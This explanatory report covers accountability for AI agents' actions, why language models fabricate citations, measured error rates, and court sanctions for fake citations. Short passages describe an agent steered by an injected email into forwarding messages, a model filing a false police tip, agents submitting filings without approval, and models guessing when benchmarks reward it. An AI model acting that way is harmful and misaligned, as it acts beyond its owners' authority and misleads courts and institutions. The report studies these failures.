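# Accountability when AI agents act: fabricated citations, unauthorised filings and unclear responsibility

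## What does it mean to be accountable for an AI agent's action?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, an email account or a court's filing portal. Businesses, law offices and private users now give agents whole tasks, such as drafting and sending a document, and the agent sometimes submits the document to an institution unsupervised. Some of these documents cite judgments or research papers that do not exist. Others are sent without any person having decided to send them. Accountability means having to explain an act to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. When a person writes and posts a letter, it is usually clear who must explain it. With an agent it can be hard to tell, partly because several companies and people contribute to the act, and partly because "responsible" has several meanings, which usually all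 apply to one person but often do not when an agent acts.

### How text becomes an act

A chatbot returns text, and a person has to act on that text for it to affect the world. The language model inside an agent also produces only text, but the software around it, called the harness, can act on that text directly. *Agent Harness Design* (2026), published by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes the harness as the loop, tools, context management and guardrails that make a working agent out of a model. The harness gives the model a list of tools and a format for calling them. When the model's output contains a call, such as an instruction to send a given message to a given address, the harness executes it, adds the result to the model's next input, and runs the model again. This cycle repeats until the task is complete or the output is a question to the user.

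Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* illustrates the loop with an expense claim. An employee asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the vendor and the amount, picks a category and submits the claim through the company's system. Without tools, Anthropic writes, "Claude can read the receipt but not file it." If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent receives that message as the result of the step and may then ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive before trying again.

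An agent with access to an employee's account can act in that employee's name. If it files an expense claim, the expense system records the claim as the employee's. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates read access from write access for this reason. An agent that can only read a database may mislead whoever relies on its summary, while one that can write to the database can change the record itself. Agents that operate a browser directly can scroll, click and type as a person would, so they can fill in a public form without an account. In 2026, one of Anthropic's models submitted a false tip to a police website.

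Most tool calls, such as running a search or saving a draft, are harmless. An action is consequential if it changes someone's legal position, finances, reputation or safety, or if it is hard to undo. A filing is a document or form that someone formally submits to a court, agency, police force or other institution, and it is nearly always consequential.

### Who controls what

Six parties stand between the training of a model and the effect of a filing.

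| Party | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Developer, which trains the model | What the model can do and how it tends to behave, including how readily it stops to ask |
| Product maker, which builds the harness around the model | The loop, the tools on offer, the default approval settings, the logs |
| Deployer, which puts the agent to work | Which accounts and data the agent can reach, and which acts need a person's approval |
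| User, who sets the task | The instruction, and the answer to any approval request |
| Signer, whose name or account stands behind the filing | Whether the document goes out in that name, provided the signer sees it first |
| Receiving institution, such as a court, journal or bank | What it accepts, from whom and on what proof |

One party can hold several of these positions. A self-represented litigant (someone in court without a lawyer) who has an agent draft and file a motion is deployer, user and signer at once. OpenAI both trains the model in ChatGPT Agent and builds the harness. In other cases, the positions are split among several parties. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and found that nearly all ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. One of the 30, HubSpot's Breeze, runs on OpenAI's models inside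 HubSpot's templates, which a business customer then fills in. HubSpot cannot anticipate every way its customers will use the agent, and the customers cannot inspect how the model behaves. Staufer and colleagues call the result "accountability diffusion", meaning that no single entity bears clear responsibility.

IMDA draws a similar chain, but it ends at the end user. That makes sense in guidance for companies that deploy agents, but for filings it leaves out the signer and the receiving institution. The receiving institution has real power. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that banks have begun to block outside agents from customer accounts because there is no agreed way to verify an agent, establish what the customer authorised or settle who is liable when something goes wrong. A court or agency that wanted to block agents would first have to recognise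 them, and 21 of the 30 products in the Index had no documented practice of disclosing by default that an AI system is at work.

People outside the chain can also influence an agent's actions by writing text that it reads. An email in the user's inbox can contain an instruction to forward the last ten messages to a stranger, and a vulnerable model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) includes case studies of agents that others steered into acting against their owner's interests. The people around such an agent still tend to hold the owner responsible, even though the agent does not reliably behave as if it answered to that owner.

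### Causing, being responsible, being accountable, being liable

Suppose a waiter serves a dish with peanuts to a guest who mentioned her allergy when she booked. The waiter caused her reaction, though nothing on his order slip warned him. The shift leader was responsible because it was their job to copy allergies from the booking onto the slip. The manager was at home that evening but is accountable, because the manager must explain the incident to the health inspector, who can order changes or close the kitchen. The company that owns the restaurant is liable because the law makes employers pay for their employees' negligence, so it pays the guest's hospital bill.

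The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart listed the senses of responsibility roughly along these lines, and Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapted his list to AI systems in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*. Under their lenient test, an actor causes an outcome if its contribution was a necessary element in a set of conditions that were together sufficient for it. Nearly everyone in the table above meets this test, because removing the training, the harness, the password, the instruction or the open portal would have prevented the filing. Tracing causes therefore seldom identifies a single actor. On their account, causing an outcome is also never enough to make an actor liable or blameworthy.

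Being responsible in the shift leader's sense means having a task or duty that comes with a role. Porter and colleagues argue that such a duty is fair only if it is clear, suits the context, is achievable with the support available, and does not conflict with the person's other duties. With agents, the difficult condition to meet is achievability. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) records regulators arguing that responsibility should lie with the deployer and not the model vendor, and practitioners replying that deployers struggle to have a human monitor every agent and every decision. Both can be right, but a company that makes one employee the overseer of more agents than anyone could follow has mostly chosen whom to blame. Porter and colleagues call a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", meaning the nearest human, who takes the blame when a larger system fails.

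Scholars most often start from Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, and Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) build on it in *No One to Blame*. Under this definition, an actor owes a forum an explanation of their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. For a filing, the forum might be a judge, a journal editor or a regulator. The actor need not be at fault. Porter and colleagues use "accountability" in a stronger sense, to mean deserving blame, which requires a person who caused the outcome, could have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen it and fell short of a standard of care. A restaurant manager, for example, owes the inspector an explanation but may deserve no blame. People arguing about AI agents often confuse the two senses and conclude that nobody has to explain an outcome because nobody is to blame for it.

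An agent can be a cause and can have tasks, but Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot have duties, because it is not a legal person in any legal system and cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. Nguyen and colleagues add that nobody can sue it, imprison it or make it feel remorse, so a forum has no consequence to impose on it. Some writers still treat the agent as responsible. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, goes through the loop step by step and makes the agent responsible for accepting or rejecting what the model recommends and what each tool returns. It places "final responsibility" for using the whole chain on the end user. This list of tasks is useful because it shows where a check belongs, but only the part about the end user could work as an account of who must answer to a judge.

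That leaves people and organisations, including some that were not directly involved in the act. The legal scholar Peter Cane, in *Role Responsibility* (2016), argues that responsibility attached to a public office rests on authority and power rather than on the physical and mental capacities of whoever holds it. Cane is writing about public institutions, but it seems reasonable to extend his argument to a company that deploys agents. The deployer had the power to grant or refuse the agent its access, which is a reason to hold it accountable even when none of its staff knew of the particular act. IMDA likewise states directly that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do.

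### Who is present at the decision point

The decision point is the moment when someone could still have stopped an action but it went ahead. In the loop, it falls between the model outputting a tool call and the harness executing it, a gap that may last milliseconds unless someone has designed it to last longer. Products differ a good deal in whether people are involved before, during or after that gap.

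A person may approve each act, but in practice products ask for approval selectively. Staufer and colleagues found three programming tools that ask for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands, and four browser agents that ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Anthropic's Claude Code has a Plan Mode in which the user approves the whole plan in advance. The user can still step in later, but has judged the plan before the individual decisions arise, and each act can then go ahead without further review.

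Alternatively, a person can watch the agent and interrupt it. Five of the 30 agents had a mode for watching critical actions live. Watching is little use without a way to stop the agent. Twenty had a documented pause or stop control, while four had no documented stop option despite running autonomously.

Six of the 30 systems in the Index, all business platforms, could run agents that start when an email arrives or a database changes, with no person involved while the task runs. Private users also run agents unattended. *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), by the law teacher Winston Ma, describes agents running on the open-source software OpenClaw that start on a timer, check their objectives and act, often while the user sleeps, sending emails and making transactions in the user's name. The Index draws all its counts from public documentation,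 so they show what vendors offered at the end of 2025 but give little evidence of how often users leave the safeguards on.

IMDA sorts human involvement into four levels. At the most autonomous level, "agent operates, human observes", the agent needs no approval during the task, though someone may audit its actions afterwards. The label doesn't distinguish live observation from a later audit, yet this difference matters most for accountability, because a person watching live can stop an action, while an auditor reading the log a week later can at best explain it.

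### Two different failures

A lawyer asks an AI agent for a brief, receives one that cites invented judgments, and signs and files it without checking it. This is an unchecked signature, because the lawyer had the power to stop the filing and a duty to read it. Courts have sanctioned people for this. In an unapproved act, by contrast, the agent submits a form or sends a message without any person having agreed to it.

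Either failure can occur without the other. The lawyer's brief was false but fully authorised, while an agent could file an accurate complaint that the client never wanted. Both can also occur together, as when an agent sends false information without authorisation. The first version of the Singapore framework, which IMDA published in January 2026, has two similar categories: "erroneous actions", such as booking an appointment for the wrong date, and "unauthorised actions", which fall outside the agent's permitted scope, for instance because it skipped a required human approval.

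An unchecked signature and an unauthorised filing need different remedies because only the first involves a person whose conduct can be corrected. Checking before signing helps prevent unchecked signatures, as do consequences for people who don't check. In one of the cases in IMDA's framework, PwC Singapore treats the output of its system for drafting internal reports as a first draft, and specialists check its accuracy and completeness before anyone relies on it. Taking away the agent's access to the filing portal would not solve that problem, since the lawyer would have filed the brief by hand.

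When an agent acts without approval, advice to read more carefully doesn't help, because nobody reviewed the action before it happened. Withholding the tool prevents such actions, as does having the harness hold the call until a person approves it. IMDA recommends access controls that make a forbidden call impossible over prompts that tell the agent not to make it. Penalties can still help, but they have to influence the deployer earlier, when it decides what the agent can access.

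Some cases don't fit neatly into either category. A user who clicks "approve" without reading falls in the same category as the lawyer, because a person was present and could have refused. A standing instruction is harder to classify. Ma's example is a user who tells an agent to "manage my inbox for the week". If the agent later accepts a supplier's new terms by email, the user has clearly permitted something, but which failure it was depends on whether that permission covers the new terms.

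## Why do AI systems cite sources that do not exist?

A language model working without a search tool has no list of judgments or papers to copy citations from. It produces a citation as it produces any other text, by calculating which words are likely to come next, and it makes the same calculation whether or not the source exists. Researchers call plausible but false output hallucination. A fabricated citation, meaning a reference to a source that does not exist, is one form of it.

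### How a model produces a citation

*Cinel v. Connick*, 15 F.3d 1338, is a real American appeals decision that begins on page 1338 of volume 15 of the Federal Reporter, third series. A model asked for a case like this writes the citation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one of the likelier ones. The model produces a party's name first, then "v.", an opponent who suits the topic, a volume, a reporter and a page.

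The model learns the format easily because every citation repeats it. The page number is harder to learn because nothing in the case name Cinel v. Connick indicates 1338. The model gives the correct number if it learned it in training, but otherwise it generates one that looks just as plausible after "F.3d". At no point in this process is the page checked in a law report.

Cleaner training data would not solve this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a model fitted well to its training text will make some errors even if every statement in that text is true. They compare writing true statements with the easier job of sorting true statements from false ones. Suppose someone takes an even mix of the two and sorts it using the model's own probabilities. If this missorts a share m, then the share of false statements in the model's own output,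 e, satisfies

e ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, which is usually small after the first stage of training. A decision has one correct first page and hundreds of plausible wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is also small for page numbers. If the model can tell valid statements from errors no better than a coin toss (m = ½), nearly every page number it writes will be wrong.

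Language models are especially likely to get a fact wrong if it appears only once in the training text. Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already derived a lower bound on the error rate for such facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which opens with the example of non-existent article titles. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The same reasoning largely applies to obscure court judgments.

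A model can bring its error rate below that minimum by declining to answer, and developers train models further to admit when they don't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that this training works poorly because most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". A model that guesses therefore scores higher than one that abstains.

According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default, but a signal that it recognises the subject switches that default off. The signal can fire even when the model recognises a person's name but has learned nothing else about them, and the model then guesses a plausible answer. A famous judge or a large airline named in a legal query might also trigger the signal. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

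*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models by having them write 108,000 computer science references from memory. Author names were wrong most often, and accuracy fell sharply after the first two references in a list. The researchers then fed one model's references back into it and trained simple detectors on its internal activity. The detectors distinguished correct from false entries with scores of 0.81 to 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So the model's internal activity contains some information about whether an author or title is wrong, but this doesn't ordinarily stop the model from generating the error. A detector trained on author names was close to useless on titles, so there is no single general signal to monitor.

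### Four kinds of false citation

A citation can also be false when the source is real. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts errors from American court filings into five types, with a wrong page number as a separate type. The examples in the table come from that paper. Damien Charlotin, a scholar who keeps a public database of court decisions on AI hallucinations, uses broader labels: fabricated, false quotes and misrepresented.

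| Error | Example from a court filing | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no case | A database lookup, unless the database has gaps |
| Wrong details for a real source | A case name followed by the database number of *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a different case | A lookup that compares the name with the number; for a wrong page, a copy with the official page breaks |
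| Invented quotation | Words attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO* that the decision does not contain | A text search of the full decision |
| Real source that does not support the claim | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, cited for a rule on defamation that it does not discuss | Reading the decision |

AI systems very often get details wrong in scientific references, even when the cited paper exists. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that only 51.7% of references that led to a real paper had the correct author list. Typically, the model named the first author correctly and invented the coauthors. Other answers gave a real title with another paper's identifier. One cardiovascular study had the index number of an orthodontics paper, and a lookup that checks only whether the number matches an existing record would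 accept it.

An empty search result does not prove that a source is invented. Liu and colleagues' test set included 132 correct citations that a search of CourtListener, a free database of American judgments, did not find. For academic references, *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) reports that automatic lookup left 36–61% of citations unresolved in nearly all its tests. A manual check of 35 of these found that 16 were fabricated and 4 were real, but could not resolve the other 15.

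### Why searching first does not fix it

Many AI products now search before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The software looks for documents whose text resembles the query and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. A model asked when the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education* can take the year from the retrieved record instead of relying on what it learned in training. Based on this method, LexisNexis, one of the two large American legal research companies, promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

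*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024; published in a law journal in 2025) tested that claim and similar ones. The researchers wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them in advance, so that they could not pick questions to suit the result. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular court or date, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers put them to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products and GPT-4, and reviewed the answers by hand. The three legal tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately, and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately.

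These figures describe products from the first half of 2024, and people often misread them. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a real source that did not support it. The range therefore does not measure how often the products invented cases, which is what LexisNexis had promised to avoid. The question set also included deliberate traps, so the rates may differ from what a lawyer would see in everyday work.

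When researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, the system returned a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, and attributed it to him. The search had probably matched on words, since the plaintiff's name was Luther and the short text used "judge" nine times. In another answer, the same product cited a decision that was still good law, but relied on that decision's description of an abortion standard that the Supreme Court had since overruled. The text resembled the question, but searching for similar text does not establish whether a rule still applies.

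*Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a database may find the correct record and still corrupt it while processing the results. The model generates the reference again, token by token. Having the correct version in its context makes a mistake less likely but does not rule it out. Software that copies the record directly into the document would avoid this step.

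### Error rates in 2026

Models still often invent references when working from memory. Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models, the newest from May 2026, to supply it without searching the web. Of the 24,518 answers, 55.4% named a paper that was not in any of four indexes. The share was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the requests, and 21.3% of the references it did supply were invented.

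Rates of false citations were much lower in legal drafting. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting prompts to eight successive default models in ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations, counting one as false only if the case did not exist or its name and number did not match. About 25% were false for the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in mid-2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The difference between the two studies is probably due largely to the task. A model drafting a brief can choose cases that appeared often in its training data, while the biomedical test required a paper to fill one particular gap, along with the paper's identifier.

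Commercial legal tools still make mistakes, though the newer tests measure different things from those Magesh and colleagues measured. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Ouyang and Hariri (2026) asked the tools to survey statutes across American jurisdictions and found that Westlaw's tool was 58% accurate and Lexis+ AI was 64% accurate. Some answers missed relevant provisions, and others misread exceptions. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a federal court in October 2026 was reviewing filings whose author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

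Research agents, which search the web over many steps and write a long report, mostly cite working links, but the linked pages often don't support the claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in this role. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. The remaining claims were not necessarily false, because the automated judge also failed claims when the evidence was unclear, and the method assigned each link to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the link may not have been intended to cover.

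Some of the web addresses that AI systems cite never existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) looked up every dead link in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages, and counted a link as invented if it had no stored copy. By that measure, 3% to 13% of links were invented, depending on the system. The rate was 10.7% for the two research agents together and 4.8% for models that ran a simple search. Google's agent accounts for most of the difference. Its rate was 13.3%, while OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, so working in many steps does not by itself produce a high rate.

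Even a low rate of false citations matters in a long document. Suppose a brief has 30 citations, each with an independent 2% chance of being false. The chance that all 30 are sound is 0.98^30, or about 55%, so the chance of at least one false citation is about 45%. At the rates Liu and colleagues measured, that chance would be about 31% for the best GPT-4o result and 87% for GPT-5.1.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they tend to cluster. If they clustered completely, 2% of briefs would contain nothing but false citations and the rest would be clean. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) allows a rough check. It tested eight combinations of search method and model on legal questions, and between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim. In one GPT-5 system answering questions on European data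 protection law, only 1.5% of claims were unsupported, but answers averaged about 18 claims each. If errors were independent, about 24% of answers would contain an unsupported claim. The observed figure was 20.1%, so assuming independence overstates the problem only slightly for that system.

### What changes when an agent does the research

An AI agent uses the text it writes at one step as material for later steps. If it invents a case while making research notes and then drafts a brief from them, nothing marks that case as doubtful unless the notes link each case to its source. The agent may then summarise the invented case's holding or write an argument that depends on it.

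Larger systems divide the work among several agents. Searchers summarise web pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a game of telephone and traces each error in the final report back to the agent that introduced it. In Nvidia's AI-Q, one of three systems tested, the researcher agents made mistakes in 70.8% of sampled sentences. Yet 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator.

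Many early mistakes never reached the report, and most of the errors in it were new, which complicates the idea that early mistakes are the main danger. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation failures, such as dropping a source or relying on a note that had none. The exact shares are uncertain because the study used only 20 research tasks and its automated labels matched human ones in 76% of sentences. Based on these findings, the researchers told the orchestrator to avoid uncited material and gave it excerpts from the original pages instead of the notes, and the share of claims with proper support rose by five percentage points.

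More searching can make the problem worse. Onweller and colleagues tested two models with limits ranging from 2 to 150 tool calls per report. As the limit rose, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the links stayed as good as before. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts from different pages when there are too many pages.

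A false reference can also appear in the sources an agent might use to check it. In June 2023 a New York judge attached an invented decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his order sanctioning the lawyers who had cited it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis both loaded its full text into their databases, with working links to other invented cases. The companies removed the text within days. An agent that looked up the case before then could have found what seemed to be confirmation.

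### Can a second model check the first?

A second model helps most as a checker if its errors fall on different citations from the first model's. In the 30-citation brief, a checker that independently caught 84% of false citations would cut the chance that any remained from 45% to about 9%. If the two models made so many of the same errors that the checker caught only half, the chance would still be 26%. These figures are also illustrative.

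A model that checks citations from memory is only partly independent of the model that wrote them. It has probably learned from much the same text, in which the same court judgments are rare, and the citation was plausible enough for a similar model to generate. Asking a model to produce the reference again is more informative than asking whether it looks right. *GhostCite* (2026) found that real references recurred across repeated runs far more than invented ones, and Topaz and colleagues found that models rarely repeated invented references already in print, so two models are unlikely to make up the same paper. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that agreement between several models and repetition within one prompt both reduced hallucination rates. However, a real but obscure case may also fail to recur.

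Searching makes the checker more independent because it brings in evidence that the first model did not supply. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from old appellate briefs and tested whether models could find them. GPT-5 found 58.2% of the errors without search and 84.4% when it could search legal databases and the web. With search, it found 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misstated holdings, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, because the official page numbers for many cases are available only on Westlaw and Lexis.

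GPT-5 found more of the errors than Claude Code running Opus 4.8, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Code's flags were correct 76.1% of the time, but it found only 62.8% of the errors. False alarms would probably make up a larger share of the flags in a careful lawyer's brief, which should contain far fewer false citations than the test, where about a quarter were false. Weaker models often treated a citation's absence from the CourtListener database as proof that it was invented. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of the correct citations that CourtListener lacked, compared with 25.0% for GPT-5.

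Checkers also run out of steps. GPT-5 reached its 30-step limit in 29.5% of the excerpts, even though a typical excerpt had only two case citations. The longest brief Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000.

Tools are more dependable when their job is narrower. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests whether a link works and whether the page ever existed, and dead links fell below 1%. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the same program but kept proposing addresses that had already been flagged. Even when a link works, the page may not support the claim, and Onweller and colleagues found that most failures were of this kind.

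How well people can check citations, with or without AI, depends on their access to the sources. Commercial legal databases can charge up to $100 a search, which many self-represented litigants cannot afford. Canada has a free national database of judgments, CanLII, and one Canadian tribunal said that checking whether a cited case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

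## Who has answered for fabricated citations in court?

Courts have held the person who signed the filing responsible. Judges have fined, suspended and removed lawyers whose briefs cited invented decisions, and it has made little difference whether the text came from ChatGPT, a legal research product or a colleague. Judges did not need new law, because signing a court filing already carried a duty to check it.

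### What a signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a litigant without one, to sign each written filing in an American federal civil case. Whoever presents the filing certifies that, to the best of their knowledge and after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances, its legal arguments are warranted by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. Presenting includes defending the document later, so a lawyer who learns that a cited case is fake and continues to rely on it breaches the rule again.

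Lawyers have a duty to inquire into the decisions they cite. They have usually met it if they read a decision but misjudged it, but not if they never opened it, however sincerely they believed in it. Arizona's appeal judges also reject good faith as an excuse. Arizona Mirror's *Arizona Court of Appeals* quotes Judge Brian Furuya, who wrote that excusing people for lack of ill intent "would legitimize reckless indifference to the truth".

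Rule 11 also limits sanctions to what is needed to deter the same conduct. A law firm is jointly responsible for its lawyers' breaches unless the circumstances are exceptional. A judge may not fine a client for bad legal arguments made by the client's lawyer. An opponent who wants sanctions must normally first give the other side 21 days to withdraw the filing, but a judge can act at once by ordering the lawyer to "show cause", meaning to explain why they should not be sanctioned.

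Federal judges can also punish abuse of the court under their inherent power, which needs no written rule, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991). This power usually applies only to conduct in bad faith, so careless citations fall mostly under Rule 11. A lawyer who lies about them afterwards can be punished under both.

In England the duty comes from professional obligations to the court. In June 2025 the Divisional Court in London decided *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* and *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* together. In the first, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases for a man seeking emergency housing. In the second, 18 of 45 cited authorities did not exist, and the solicitor had taken them from research his client had done with AI. The court held that lawyers must check research done with AI against authoritative sources before using it, even when someone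 else did it. It listed possible consequences ranging from public criticism and costs orders to contempt of court and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. Charlotin records a public admonishment and a referral to the solicitors' regulator in a later English case, *Cork v Smith* (May 2026).

In Canada's best-known ruling, *Zhang v. Chen* (2024), a British Columbia lawyer in a dispute over a father's time with his children had cited two cases that ChatGPT invented. The judge refused to award punitive costs because the lawyer had not meant to deceive anyone, but ordered her to pay personally for the extra work she had caused her opponent. The European Court of Human Rights has been harsher, banning a Romanian lawyer over a submission full of inaccuracies and citation mistakes, as So reported in *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (2026).

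### What the main rulings decided

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) was the first of these cases to become widely known. An airline passenger's lawyer in New York researched a brief with ChatGPT, and a colleague signed it without reading the decisions it cited. Both lawyers stood by those decisions after the airline said it could not find them. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, read the order and reports that the judge based the finding of bad faith on "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court".

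In *Lexos Media v. Overstock*, a patent case in Kansas, only one lawyer had used ChatGPT, but in February 2026 the judge fined four, describing the duty to verify as "nondelegable". Other judges are more forgiving towards a lawyer who receives a brief from others. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers in breach but sanctioned only two. The third was the local lawyer, who said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. On a strict reading of the rule, the late arrival is no excuse, since he could have declined to file.

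In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, Vice Chancellor Lori Will rejected delegation as an excuse for false citations. The plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and legal propositions. Their lawyer, Richard Rollo, first blamed an oversight in a paralegal's check. His corrected brief removed the quotation marks from the false statements of law but kept the statements. He also complained that the other side should have discussed the errors with him before telling the judge. Will replied that there is "nothing to negotiate" when a lawyer gives a court false citations. She wrote that a lawyer cannot discharge the duty to avoid such errors by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program".

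Will ordered both Rollo and his firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, to explain themselves. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that in November 2026 she required Rollo to pay $2,500 himself but excused the firm. Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was testing an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use. He left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and filed the brief without verifying them himself. The firm had a policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training. Will accepted those safeguards as exceptional circumstances that excused the firm.

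That gives firms a reason to adopt a policy and train people, which is probably good. It also means a firm can escape responsibility because of safeguards that had just failed to stop the person best placed to know them.

Using professional legal software does not excuse a lawyer either. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States of America v. John C. Farris* (2026), a criminal appeal from Kentucky, the lawyer used CoCounsel, a Westlaw product. According to Vaquill, the judges warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

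A court can act on fabricated citations without establishing that anyone used AI. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked enough and could not explain where they came from, but denied that generative AI had written that part. As Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) recounts, the court removed the citations and the arguments attached to them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel without deciding how the cases got there. This is sensible because the duty to check is the same whatever produced the text, and proving what software someone used months earlier could be expensive.

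Government lawyers owe the same duty. *Fivehouse v. Department of Defense*, a federal case in North Carolina, concerned false material in the government's brief. Brinsa describes a published finding by the Justice Department's misconduct office about an unnamed federal prosecutor. After a court questioned his invented quotations, the prosecutor blamed a draft filed by mistake and did not mention that he had used AI. The office found that he had knowingly and intentionally violated his duty of candour.

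Courts usually rely on an opponent with an interest in finding errors, and in *Leiske* the defendants caught them. That safeguard is weaker if the opponent works the same way. *This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario* (Amir, 2026) describes a Mississippi case in which both sides had cited false cases and the judge removed lawyers on both sides.

### What a lawyer does after the error comes out

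Much of the difference between penalties comes from what the lawyer did after filing the citations. In an August 2026 opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware declined to sanction a lawyer because he had disclosed his errors quickly and had not been evasive. The Colorado lawyer in *People v. Crabill* (2023) noticed the problem before his hearing, kept quiet and then falsely blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days.

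Two federal appeal courts have said that candour could have reduced the sanctions they imposed. Vaquill quotes the Fifth Circuit, in *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), as saying that it would probably have imposed less than $2,500 had the lawyer been "more forthcoming". In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It said that prompt disclosure and an apology might have led to a lighter sanction.

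The largest sum Vaquill found imposed on an American lawyer was $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Much as Rollo did, the lawyers had deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported, and the court called this a coverup.

Courts have good reason to reward candour, because a quick admission spares the opponent and the judge a search for something that does not exist. But rewarding candour also means that anyone prepared to apologise faces a fairly light penalty for filing unchecked work.

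### What the count of cases shows

Most of what is known about the scale of fabricated citations in court comes from Charlotin's database. It held 206 cases in July 2025, when NPR (2025) interviewed him, about 712 at the end of that year, and more than 1,300 in April 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the latest count, 2,334 as of 23 November.

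The data Vaquill downloaded on 12 October 2026 had 2,184 entries, 1,492 of them American. Self-represented litigants accounted for 885 of the American entries (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). Entries involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

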